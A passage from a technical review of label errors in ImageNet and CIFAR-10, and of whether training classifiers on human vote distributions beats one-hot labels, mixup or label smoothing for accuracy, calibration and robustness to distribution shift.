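The error rates differ partly because they count different things as errors. ReImageNet's 12% is the sum of its last two columns, so it includes images with no ImageNet class. Northcutt's 5.83% seems to also include images whose official label is valid but incomplete. The 5,440 images in that row are only the suspicious ones. Of these, 1,398 have a wrong label, 891 have no valid label, and 597 have a valid official label plus at least one other. All three groups are needed to reach 5.8% of the full validation set, and the rate falls to 4.6% without the 597. Counting errors in this broader way would raise ReImageNet's rate from 12% to 43%.

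The labels depend just as much on who judged the images. The label set from Tsipras's untrained workers excludes the official label for 14.8% of images, compared with 2.3% for the set from Shankar's experts. Worker error probably accounts for much of the 14.8%. The workers settled on a single label other than the official one for 1,327 images. On these, GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that takes text and images, agreed with the workers 29% of the time and with ReImageNet 58% of the time.

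Expert review can raise the measured error rate as well as lower it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had a specialist check four similar classes of animal. The official label was right for 68% of the images of minks, 44% of weasels, 32% of polecats and 2% of black-footed ferrets. Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets were domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) worked with ecologists on 269 classes, mainly of wild animals. They found an error rate of 12%, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

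Some of the disagreement comes entirely from how the classes are named and defined. Every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no class for kayaks. All 50 labels are wrong by the dictionary definition of "canoe", but right if the class is defined by its images. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class rather than discard its images, which keeps their error rate down. Other classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook" or "sunglass" and "sunglasses", overlap so much that no annotator could separate them.

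Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelings image by image. They found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but only 33% of the validation images had received identical labels from those studies. The studies therefore agreed on somewhat more than half of the images they shared. An error rate from any one study depends heavily on that study's labeling rules.

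The share of images with several labels depends mostly on how thoroughly annotators search each image. ReaL kept the official label wherever six networks agreed on it, so any second object in those 25,111 images went unrecorded. Of the images that people checked, about 29% had several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's figure. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object. They dropped this rule because some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and the result depended on how far each person zoomed in. Their final rule was to label what stands out at first sight, but they attribute their high rate of images with several labels partly to the earlier, exhaustive approach.

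Anzaku and colleagues relabeled ImageNetV2, a newer test set of 10,000 images collected in much the same way as the original. They showed annotators up to 20 suggested labels per image and found that 47.88% of the images had two or more labels. They also cite an estimate of 34.4% for the same test set, based on a sample of 1,000 images.

### What the official labels still reward

When an image has a set of valid labels, researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the network's top class is in the set. By 2020, two networks scored about 90.5% on ReaL, compared with 90.0% for the official labels. Leading networks were also surprisingly good at predicting which of several correct labels was the official one. Images from the class "desktop computer" usually contain a monitor and a keyboard too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the valid labels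 would match the official one about 30% of the time, while two of the best networks did so 71% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues found that networks chose the official label far more often than chance would predict, even on images where annotators had named a different main object. The computer's prominence is therefore probably not the full explanation. Pictures from the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent. A network can do well on them by learning that ImageNet images of a uniform with a spiked helmet are labeled "pickelhaube".

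ReImageNet shows the same pattern in newer models. On images that contain at least one ImageNet class, GPT-5.4 scores 72.5% against the official labels and 77.6% against the new ones. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, gains only 0.1 points, from 91.3% to 91.4%, even though a third of the images now have more than one accepted label.

EVA-02 matches the official label on about 43,940 images, but the official label is still valid on at most 42,570 of those. On the other 1,370 or more, EVA-02 gives a label that the ReImageNet annotators rejected. Only 4,150 images have a rejected official label and a valid replacement, and a network choosing at random among 1,000 classes would match the rejected label on about four of them. Either EVA-02 has learned ImageNet's systematic mistakes, or some of the official labels were right and the annotators, who were not wildlife experts, were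 wrong.

As with CIFAR-10, the official ImageNet labels partly reflect the web search used to collect the images, so a network trained on what people see would score lower against those labels for not reproducing the search's influence.

### What training on ImageNet has used instead

All of these relabelings cover validation images. Training on those images would make them unusable for testing, and there are few of them. The validation set has 50 images per class, of which Tsipras and colleagues covered ten, while CIFAR-10H has 1,000 per class. The new class definitions also don't necessarily apply to the training set, where the class "canoe" does contain canoes.

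Beyer and colleagues therefore tried to improve training without new human labels. They split the training set into ten parts and predicted the labels of each part with a large network, BiT-L, trained on the other nine. They then removed the images whose official label differed from BiT-L's prediction, about 10% of the total. Separately, they replaced softmax with sigmoid outputs. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, against the official labels. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

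| Training method | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, softmax | 76.0% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| All images, sigmoid | 76.3% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Filtered images, softmax | 76.4% | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Filtered images, sigmoid | 76.6% | 78.2% | 78.5% |

With ordinary training, accuracy drops after 270 epochs, and Beyer and colleagues suspect that the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Filtering and sigmoid outputs together prevent the drop. They highlight a gain of 2.5 points, which compares the last row with ordinary training at 90 epochs. The gain over the best ordinary result, 76.9%, is 1.6 points. The best result on ReaL also rises, from 82.9% to 84.3%, so the improvement isn't just a better fit to quirks of the official labels.

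Neither change gives the network a second label for an image. When the official label is "mouse", the target for "keyboard" is still 0, even if the picture contains one. Sigmoid outputs only mean that raising the probability of one class doesn't have to lower the other's. BiT-L was also trained on images outside ImageNet, so some of the benefit of filtering may come from information that isn't in ResNet-50's original training set. Any gain from filtering comes from cleaner labels, which are also an alternative explanation for the results with CIFAR-10H.

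*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun et al., 2021) added labels to the training set by using a trained network to label different regions of each image, so that a picture of a desk could be labeled "mouse" in one place and "keyboard" in another. Vasudevan and colleagues describe the resulting improvements as small, both on the official labels and on sets of valid labels. But the added labels mark where objects are and don't measure how often people disagree about them.

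Neither of these experiments trained a classifier on human label distributions. The nearest ImageNet equivalent to CIFAR-10H is ImageNet-16H, which Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. For each image in a small set from ImageNet, several people each chose one of 16 broad classes, so their answers form a distribution. The set is too small to train a full ImageNet classifier, but it can be used to check whether a network's probabilities match the distribution of people's answers.

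## Do classifiers trained on human distributions generalize better to new kinds of images?

ImageNet has too few human label distributions to train on, but Peterson and colleagues used its photographs in their first experiment to test networks trained on CIFAR-10H. They trained some networks on vote shares and others on one-hot labels, then tested both kinds on image sets increasingly different from the training images. They predicted that human labels would help most on the sets least like the training images. One reason to expect this is that an unfamiliar animal seldom looks like a typical member of any class, and vote shares carry information about such in-between cases.

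### Eight networks, each trained two ways

The team used eight convolutional networks, which find patterns by sliding small learned filters across an image. They were VGG, ResNet, ResNet preact, Wide ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, PyramidNet and Shake-Shake, the state of the art among the eight. The team trained all of them from scratch, using only CIFAR-10H images.

For each architecture and each kind of label, the team trained ten networks, each on a different 9,000 of the 10,000 images, and averaged the results. This gave 160 networks, each trained for up to 150 epochs. The team tried four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and 0.1 worked best in every case. For the other settings, they used the default values from a public code collection.

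Averaging over ten networks makes the results steadier, but the ten runs aren't independent, because any two of the training sets share 8,000 images.

### The test sets

The test set closest to the CIFAR-10H images is CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. Both sets come from the same collection, so there is almost no distribution shift between them.

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set that other researchers built to find out whether years of testing on the same CIFAR-10 images had made networks look better than they were. They took its images from Tiny Images, the large web collection behind CIFAR-10, and matched CIFAR-10's mix of subtypes within each class. Peterson and colleagues used two versions with 2,000 images each. Version 6 has 200 images per class, while version 4, the original, is unbalanced. The two versions share about 90% of their images, so testing on both adds little to testing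 on one.

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs from matching classes. For example, ImageNet's airliners and bombers both count as "airplane". Peterson and colleagues used only the 210,000 ImageNet pictures. These have the same class names as CIFAR-10, but a different team collected them in a different way.

Peterson and colleagues built the last set, ImageNet-Far, themselves. It also consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, but from classes that don't clearly belong under the CIFAR-10 names. Ibexes and gazelles count as "deer", and zebras as "horse".

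ImageNet-Far counts ibexes and gazelles as deer, although neither is one. A network is marked correct for choosing the class that an unfamiliar animal most resembles, and human confusions contain similar knowledge. The set may therefore favor human labels more than other kinds of shift would, such as fog, blur or a different camera, which the experiment didn't test.

### Does the benefit grow with the shift?

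All eight architectures had higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy against the test labels on every test set when trained on human distributions rather than one-hot labels. These eight comparisons are not independent, because they share the same votes, training images and test images. Even so, the large test sets make the results unlikely to be due to chance. CIFAR-10.1 is less reliable on its own, because with 2,000 images a single network's accuracy has a standard error of nearly one percentage point.

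Peterson and colleagues reported that the benefit grows the further the test images are from the training images. The table gives their averages for the nearest and furthest test sets. The percentage changes in errors and odds are calculated from those averages.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one-hot labels | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| Accuracy, human distributions | 84.5% | 51.4% |
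| Gain in percentage points | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduction in errors | 6% | 4% |
| Increase in the odds of a right answer | 8% | 8% |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot labels | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, human distributions | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reduction in cross-entropy | 29% | 38% |

The accuracy gain in percentage points is twice as large on ImageNet-Far. But the one-hot networks also make three times as many errors there, so training on human labels removes a smaller share of them. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rise by about 8% on both sets.

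This pattern could arise even if human labels raised the score of the right class, relative to its strongest rival, by the same small amount on every image. When a network gets about half the images right, the two scores are close on many of them, so a small increase corrects many answers. At 84% accuracy, the scores are close on fewer images, so the same increase corrects fewer answers. The accuracy figures therefore show that human labels remain useful under shift, but not that they become more useful.

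The cross-entropy results support the claim better. Cross-entropy falls by 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 on ImageNet-Far, a difference much too large to be due to rounding. The percentage reductions are less certain. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but both figures are rounded to one decimal place, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. That range includes the 38% reduction on ImageNet-Far.

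Shrunken pictures of unfamiliar animals are probably more ambiguous as well as further from the training images, and human distributions may help with ambiguity wherever it occurs. Pavlovic and colleagues found that on a deliberately ambiguous set of handwritten digits, training on distributions added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy over majority labels, even though the training and test images were of the same kind. To separate the effects of distance and ambiguity, researchers would need human votes on the shifted images, so that they could compare near and far images that people find equally hard.

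### Why the loss can fall while accuracy barely moves

Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy improves when the right class gets more probability, even if another class still comes first.

Two networks can have the same accuracy but different losses. For example, if a photograph of an ibex counts as "deer", a network that gives horse a probability of 0.98 and deer 0.005 has a loss of 5.3, while one that gives horse 0.70 and deer 0.20 has a loss of 1.6. Both networks misclassify the image.

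Confident mistakes like the first one must be common among the one-hot networks. They classified almost half of ImageNet-Far correctly, but their average loss was 2.9, worse than the 2.3 they would have got by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. The networks trained on human distributions had an average loss of 1.8.

The averages also give a rough estimate of how much probability these networks assigned to the right class when they were wrong. If right answers added nothing to the loss, the one-hot networks' mistakes had an average loss of 2.9 divided by 0.506, or 5.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the right class. For the networks trained on votes, the same calculation gives a loss of 3.7 and a probability of about 2.5%. Right answers do add a little to the loss, so the true probabilities are somewhat higher. But even an eightfold increase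 from 0.3% almost never makes the right class the top prediction, which is why accuracy rose by only two points.

A network can lower its loss this way without learning anything new about ibexes. If the other eight classes in the example share the remaining probability equally, halving all the first network's logits lowers horse to 0.70 and raises deer to 0.05. The loss drops from 5.3 to 3.0, but the top answer is still "horse", because halving the logits never changes which class comes first. The networks trained on votes were much less confident when wrong, so an unknown part of the cross-entropy gain may come from lower confidence alone.

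Wrong test labels would exaggerate the effect further. The CINIC-10 pictures and ImageNet-Far get their labels from ImageNet, where relabeling projects have found many mistakes in the validation set. When the label is wrong, a network that correctly identifies the picture is penalized more the more confident it is. If 5% of the labels were wrong, they would add 0.35 to the average loss of a network that gave each of them a probability of 0.001, but only 0.20 if it gave each a probability of 0.02.

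### The second guess

Peterson and colleagues also introduced a measure called second-best accuracy. They give no formula, but it presumably means the share of images for which the network's second most probable class matches the second most common human answer. If most people call a picture a cat and the next largest group calls it a dog, a network gets credit for ranking dog second. The networks trained on human distributions averaged about 5% better on this measure.

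That result measures agreement with people, rather than performance under distribution shift, because the team measured it only on the held-out CIFAR-10H images. The other test sets have no human votes to compare with. The result is also hard to interpret for many images, because a unanimous vote has no second answer and many other second answers rest on one or two clicks that may have been mistakes. The score depends on how the team handled those cases.

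The gain shows that the networks learned something from the votes that carried over to new images. This isn't surprising, because only these networks were trained on second-choice labels.

### Independent tests on CIFAR-10H

*Human uncertainty improves object classification*, a conference abstract by Peterson, Battleday and Griffiths (2019), also reports that the benefit grows as test images differ more from the training images. It comes from the same team and uses the same dataset, so it adds no independent support.

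The best independent evidence comes from *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a ResNet-34A network on 70% of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 30%, with equal numbers from each class. They used 3,000 of CIFAR-10's original training images to choose the best version of the network during training. Over ten runs of each method, accuracy against the original labels averaged 65.2% after training on those labels, 65.7% with majority labels and 66.6% with human distributions.

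The gain over the original labels is 1.4 points, about four times its standard error across the ten runs. The gain over majority labels is 1.0 point, a little over twice its standard error.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey with its own experiments, used the same setup to compare many more ways of learning from annotators. Some of its results are identical to those from 2020, so it probably reuses some runs and shouldn't count as a second replication. The table shows a selection of the results. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the network's probabilities and the human votes with the average of the two. It is zero for a perfect match and, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit.

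| Training target | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against votes | Jensen–Shannon divergence from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 65.6% | 2.61 | 0.405 |
| Majority labels | 65.3% | 2.63 | 0.399 |
| Human distributions | 66.5% | 1.11 | 0.427 |
| Repeated labels | 68.5% | 1.06 | 0.415 |
| Original labels, with distributions as a second task | 62.3% | 4.03 | 0.415 |

The first two rows are almost the same because the labels are almost the same. Uma and colleagues found that the majority label matches the original on 99.21% of the images, so the two differ on about 79 of the 10,000.

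Training on human distributions improves accuracy by one percentage point over the original labels, about as much as Peterson and colleagues found on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Whether it also brings predictions closer to the votes depends on the measure. Cross-entropy against the votes again falls far more, by over half, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is slightly worse than with one-hot labels. This is probably because most CIFAR-10H votes are nearly unanimous. A very confident network fits those votes almost perfectly when it is right, and its penalty when it is wrong is small because the divergence has an upper limit. A network that spreads its probability is penalized a little on every clear image.

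"Repeated labels" gives the network a separate example for each class that annotators chose for an image, and weights each example's loss by the number of votes. For a picture with 30 votes for cat, 15 for dog and 6 for deer, the three losses add up to exactly 51 times the soft cross-entropy, so the network gets the same information as it does from the distribution. Yet accuracy is nearly two points higher with repeated labels, probably because multiplying the loss changes the size of the training steps, and splitting each image into several examples changes the number and order of those steps. Differences in the training procedure alone can therefore change accuracy by more than the whole gain from human distributions, so a one-point gain is hard to attribute to the labels unless the training settings suit both methods equally well.

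The last row shows that more human information doesn't always help. The network in that row learned the original label and the human distribution side by side, and its accuracy was three points lower than with the original labels alone. Uma and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10H contains too little disagreement for the distributions to add anything useful to the original labels. That doesn't explain why the same distributions did better than the original labels when used alone.

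Their comparison of two ways to turn votes into probabilities is an accidental control. For one picture labeled "deer", 33 annotators chose dog, 13 chose deer and 4 chose horse. Dividing by the total gives 66%, 26% and 8%. Applying softmax to the counts gives dog more than 99.99%, because e^33 is vastly larger than e^13. With about 51 votes per image, softmax turns nearly every distribution into a majority label. Training on the softmax targets gave 65.5% accuracy, about the same as training on majority labels. Training on the true shares gave 66.6% in the 2020 paper.

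Uma and colleagues also tested LabelMe, a set of 10,000 photographs of scenes such as streets, forests and coasts, in eight classes. Annotators gave only about 2.5 labels per image and often contradicted the reference labels. Using features from a pretrained VGG-16, the network reached 80.4% accuracy with majority labels, 84.9% with distributions and 97.2% with the reference labels. Distributions can therefore help much more when votes are few and unreliable than they do on CIFAR-10H, but good labels may help even more. Softmax worked better than simple division here because it gives some probability to classes that no annotator chose.

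All of these tests used held-out images from the same collection as the training images. They support a gain of about one point on familiar kinds of images, but don't test whether the gain is larger on unfamiliar kinds, or whether there is any gain at all.

### Newer networks

Work from 2026 still uses CIFAR-10H, but for other questions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh train on 80% of its images and test on the remaining 20%. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026), "shift" refers to a change in the loss, not in the images. The paper compares features learned from hard labels with features learned from human distributions, keeping both fixed after training. Accuracy was similar, but cross-entropy against the votes was 0.936 with the hard-label features and 0.769 with the human-distribution features, where the lowest possible value was 0.147. This suggests that training on distributions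 changes what a network extracts from an image as well as how confident its final answer is. It leaves open whether the features learned from distributions work better on new kinds of images, such as an ibex.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trains a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and uses the human votes only to test how closely the network's uncertainty matches people's.

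No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the shift test with vision transformers or with networks pretrained on large image collections. The evidence for better generalization to new kinds of images still comes from the 2019 experiment.

The networks in that experiment were weak by today's standards, mainly because the training set was small. An accuracy of 83.5% means about one error in six, whereas the best CIFAR-10 classifiers now make fewer than one in a hundred. Vote shares may partly compensate for the small training set by indicating which cats look like dogs. DenseNet's features predict human votes well, which suggests that a network trained on many more pictures may already have learned this.

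Peterson and colleagues' later results also suggest that the benefit shrinks. After training the networks on the 50,000 images and then on CIFAR-10H, they reported "no loss in accuracy" from human labels but no gain either. For ResNet, cross-entropy on version 4 of CIFAR-10.1 still fell from 0.60 with one-hot labels to 0.50 with human distributions, but for Shake-Shake, the strongest of the eight networks, it fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. They did not report results for these stronger networks on ImageNet-Far, where they had found the largest gains in their first experiment.

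Uma and colleagues' network was even weaker. Its accuracy was about 18 points lower than that of Peterson and colleagues' network, although it trained on only 2,000 fewer images (7,000 instead of 9,000). Most of that gap probably comes from the training procedure, so it is harder to say how much of the one-point gain would remain in a well-trained network.

The short list of classes matters too. An ibex counts as a deer in ImageNet-Far because CIFAR-10 has no better class for it. ImageNet has a class for ibexes, so a network trained on its 1,000 classes would instead have to recognize an ibex in an unusual setting or tell it apart from similar animals. Human votes among ten broad classes contain little information about how to do either.

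## Does the gain come from human information, from softness, or from corrected labels?

Networks trained on human distributions are about one percentage point more accurate on familiar kinds of images than networks trained on one-hot labels, and their cross-entropy is much lower. These gains have at least three possible causes, and comparing only these two kinds of label can't show which are responsible.

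Human votes may help because they contain information about each particular image, such as that one cat could be mistaken for a dog and another could not. If that information produces the gain, the labels have to be collected from people.

The gain could come from softness alone. Any target that assigns less than 100% to every class stops pushing the network toward full confidence. It therefore acts as a regularizer, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. A formula can soften labels without additional human annotation.

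The gain could also come from corrected labels. If most annotators say a picture labeled "deer" shows a horse, a network trained on only the majority label still benefits from the correction. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that earlier studies confused this effect, the mode shift, with the benefit of soft labels.

Researchers separate these explanations by training on targets that have only some of the properties of human distributions. Label smoothing, for example, takes a little probability from the labeled class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion.

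| Training target | Soft | Shows which classes people confuse | Specific to the image | Corrects wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-hot label | No | No | No | No |
| Majority label | No | No | No | Yes |
| Label smoothing or mixup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Class-level soft label | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing original labels with majority labels isolates the effect of correcting labels, and comparing original labels with smoothed ones isolates the effect of softness. Comparing class-level labels with human distributions comes closest to isolating the effect of information about each image, but it also includes some effect of correction, because only the human distributions correct wrong labels.

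### Fine-tuning networks that are already accurate

In their from-scratch experiment, Peterson and colleagues compared human distributions only with one-hot labels. They added more controls in a second experiment. They started with the same eight architectures, already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and fine-tuned (continued training) each network on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H images with one of five targets.

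Fine-tuning on one-hot labels controls for the extra 9,000 images. For mixup, a blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a truck picture has the target 70% cat and 30% truck. The team drew the proportions at random and tuned the blending strength for each architecture. For the class-level labels, they averaged the human distributions of all the images in each class, which gave ten targets. The other two kinds of target were the human distribution itself and label sampling, with a new label drawn for each image in every epoch.

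The table gives cross-entropy, where lower is better. The first three columns are averages over the eight networks, calculated from the published figures. The other three show individual networks on version 4 of CIFAR-10.1.

| Fine-tuning target | Held-out human votes | Held-out original labels | CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet preact | PyramidNet | Shake-Shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.620 | 0.164 | 0.549 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
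| One-hot labels | 0.531 | 0.140 | 0.465 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Mixup | 0.448 | 0.138 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Class-level soft labels | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.404 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Human distributions | 0.308 | 0.159 | 0.395 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Sampled human labels | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.379 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

All eight networks predicted the held-out votes better when trained on human distributions than on class-level labels, by 0.07 to 0.09. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that information about individual images matters. Both targets come from the same votes, but the class-level label is the same for every cat image, so a network can't learn from it which cat images are ambiguous.

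If nine of ten cat images are clear and the votes on the tenth split evenly between cat and dog, the class-level label is 95% cat and 5% dog for all ten. A network that predicts this label for every image has an average soft cross-entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for one that matches the votes on each image.

Scoring on held-out votes favors the networks trained on votes, though. CIFAR-10.1 is a more neutral test because it has ordinary one-hot labels, and the advantage nearly disappears there. Class-level labels alone provide 87% of the average improvement from one-hot labels to human distributions. They beat the human distributions for two of the eight networks, ResNet preact and PyramidNet. Mixup also beat the human distributions for two, ResNet and ResNet preact.

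Sampled labels did better on CIFAR-10.1, where no control beat them for any of the eight networks. Sampled labels and full distributions contain the same human information, but for ResNet preact their results differ by 0.07, more than the difference between most of the targets. With only 2,000 test images and no published intervals, the ranking of the targets on CIFAR-10.1 is uncertain.

Measured against the held-out original labels, fine-tuning on human distributions gave a higher loss than one-hot fine-tuning for seven of the eight networks and the same loss for ResNet. On CIFAR-10.1 it gave a lower loss for all eight. Lower confidence could produce both results. For example, a network might give the right class a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, and softening might change these to 0.95 and 0.05. If the network is right 98.5% of the time, its loss rises from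 0.08 to 0.10. If it is right 93% of the time, its loss falls from 0.33 to 0.26. Softening adds a little loss on each correct answer and removes much more on each mistake, so it lowers the average loss on the harder test set, where mistakes are more common.

Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from mimicking human uncertainty rather than from soft labels in general. They also wrote that mixup was less effective than any method using human information. That is not true of three networks in their own results, ResNet, ResNet preact and DenseNet, where mixup matched the held-out votes better than class-level human labels did. Mixup was also unreliable, and with Shake-Shake it matched the votes worse than one-hot fine-tuning did (0.63 against 0.51, where lower is better).

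The experiment's last comparison concerns knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities. Before fine-tuning, the eight networks had seen only one-hot labels, and the best of them scored 0.46 on the human votes. The average of all eight networks' predictions scored 0.41. Averaging produces soft predictions wherever the networks disagree, and this alone closed two-thirds of the gap between a typical network before fine-tuning (0.62) and one fine-tuned on human distributions (0.31).

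The human-tuned networks' probabilities still matched people better than the ensemble's did, at 0.26 to 0.35 each, but those networks had also trained on 9,000 more images. Nobody trained a network on the ensemble's predictions, so the result doesn't show how well such a network would do.

### Majority labels and smoothing on the same images

The fine-tuning experiment included neither majority labels nor label smoothing. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested both on CIFAR-10H, along with mixup. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000, ten times for each target. The last column gives the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the votes. It would be 1 if both entropies ranked the images in the same order.

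| Training target | Accuracy | Cross-entropy against votes | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 85.7% | 0.728 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.553 | 0.25 |
| Human distributions | 86.9% | 0.510 | 0.39 |

Corrected labels can't explain why human distributions scored 1.2 points higher than majority labels, because majority labels already include any corrections. Corrections could hardly have had much effect on CIFAR-10H anyway, since the majority label differs from the original on only about 79 images.

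Softness is a stronger alternative explanation. Mixup raised accuracy by 2.5 points over majority labels, twice as much as human distributions did, and achieved 80% of their reduction in cross-entropy. But mixup also trains the network on blended images, so its benefit doesn't come from soft labels alone. Label smoothing, which changes only the labels, achieved 47% of the human distributions' reduction in cross-entropy and almost none of their gain in accuracy. A different amount of smoothing might have done better, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh don't report how much they used.

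The correlations show more clearly what the votes contribute. Compared with training on majority labels, smoothing and mixup made the network's uncertainty correlate less with people's, while human distributions made it correlate more. These images were held out, so the network can't have memorized which ones are ambiguous and must have learned something about what ambiguous images look like.

### Changing only 900 labels

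Collins and colleagues ran a smaller test in their work on CIFAR-10S, for which annotators gave probabilities. Of the 7,000 training images, 6,100 always kept their original one-hot labels, and only the labels on the other 900 changed. They trained three architectures five times each and tested them on 3,000 held-out CIFAR-10H distributions. Their calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. The ranges are 95% intervals.

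| Labels on the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2.03 ± 0.18 | 0.277 ± 0.01 |
| Random | 1.77 ± 0.16 | 0.226 ± 0.02 |
| Uniform | 1.60 ± 0.13 | 0.203 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.33 ± 0.07 | 0.201 ± 0.01 |

Collins and colleagues don't define the random and uniform labels. "Random" could mean a random class or a random distribution. "Uniform" most naturally means a probability of 10% for every class, which would remove all information about what the picture shows. If so, the networks did better with no class information on these 900 images than with the original labels.

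For calibration, the human votes added nothing measurable to the uniform labels: the difference is 0.002, and the intervals extend five to ten times that far on either side. For cross-entropy, the uniform labels achieved 61% of the total improvement. The intervals for uniform and CIFAR-10H labels don't overlap, so the remaining 39% is unlikely to be chance. On a second test set of 100 images with CIFAR-10S labels, the order was the same (2.92 for uniform labels and 2.56 for CIFAR-10H labels), but the intervals overlap.

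The uniform labels also contain human information, so the gain from them can't be attributed to softness alone. Collins and colleagues chose 886 of the 1,000 images they relabeled because the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about them most. A uniform label on one of these images therefore marks it as one that people found hard. Putting uniform labels on 900 randomly chosen images would be a better test of softness.

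The choice of images also makes hard labels look worse. The 886 images probably include most of the roughly 79 CIFAR-10H images whose majority label differs from the original, since annotators usually split their votes on such images. Some of the improvement over hard labels may therefore come from no longer training on wrong labels. The study did not train a control on majority labels, which would have tested this.

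An appendix to the same paper compares human votes with label smoothing. Cross-entropy was 1.37 ± 0.19 with smoothing and 1.29 ± 0.08 with CIFAR-10H votes given to the network one at a time. Calibration error was 0.175 ± 0.05 with smoothing and 0.194 ± 0.01 with votes. Neither difference is larger than its uncertainty, so this is not firm evidence that votes work better than smoothing. Collins and colleagues defend the votes by arguing that smoothing gives "ship" and "dog" the same probability for an image of a deer.

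### How soft, and soft toward what

That defense can be made precise. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, consider soft labels that combine a one-hot label with a distribution over the other classes:

soft label = λ × one-hot label + (1 − λ) × distribution over the other classes

They prove that the KL divergence between the true distribution and such a label is the sum of two parts. One depends only on how much probability the labeled class receives. The other depends only on how the rest is divided, and equals

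(1 − p(y)) × KL(true shares of the other classes ‖ assumed shares of the other classes)

where p(y) is the true probability of the labeled class. The two parts can be improved separately.

Suppose an image gets 30 votes for cat, 15 for dog and 6 for deer, and that these votes are the true distribution. A smoothed label that gives cat 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes has a KL divergence of 0.99 nats from the votes. Giving cat too much probability accounts for 0.33 of this, and dividing the rest wrongly among the other classes accounts for 0.66. If the label instead divides the remaining 10% evenly between dog and deer, the first part stays at 0.33 but the second falls to 0.04, for a total of 0.37.

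Putting the remaining probability on the plausible alternatives therefore makes a soft label much more accurate without lowering the probability of cat. Sugiyama and Uchida tested whether this also makes classifiers more accurate. On eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, they gave the labeled class 90% and split the rest between the one or two most probable other classes. Networks trained on these labels were more accurate than networks trained with label smoothing that also gave the labeled class 90%, on every dataset and at every training-set size.

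This is good evidence that the content of a soft label matters as well as its softness. But the experiment involved no annotators. A neural network supplied the "true" distributions, and the one-hot labels were random draws from them. Whenever a draw produced an improbable class, the most probable other class was the network's first choice. The extra information therefore also corrected some wrong labels, so this experiment, too, mixes the benefit of plausible alternatives with the benefit of corrections.

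### Separating soft labels from corrected ones

Corrected labels can explain only a small part of the gain on CIFAR-10H, because so few labels change. They could explain more on datasets with worse labels. Pavlovic and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the two effects separately.

They selected about 5,500 easy, ambiguous and hard images from two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection in which each label is the digit the writer meant to write, so a 7 that looks like a 1 is still labeled 7. Ambiguous-MNIST contains artificial digits made by blending the internal representations of two digits in a generative network. Its labels are probability distributions produced by a classifier.

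Each of 480 annotators judged about 70 images, so each image received about six annotations. For every digit from 0 to 9, the annotator answered yes, no or unsure. In the main version of the soft labels, a yes counts as 1 and an unsure as 0.5, and each annotator's answers are scaled to add up to 1 before averaging. For example, someone who answers yes to the digit 1 and unsure to the digit 7 contributes 67% to 1 and 33% to 7. If an annotator rejected all ten digits, the vote went to an eleventh class, "not a digit".

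Annotators agreed completely on about 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the ambiguous ones. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the ambiguous ones. The sample deliberately included many hard images, so the 3% isn't an estimate for MNIST as a whole.

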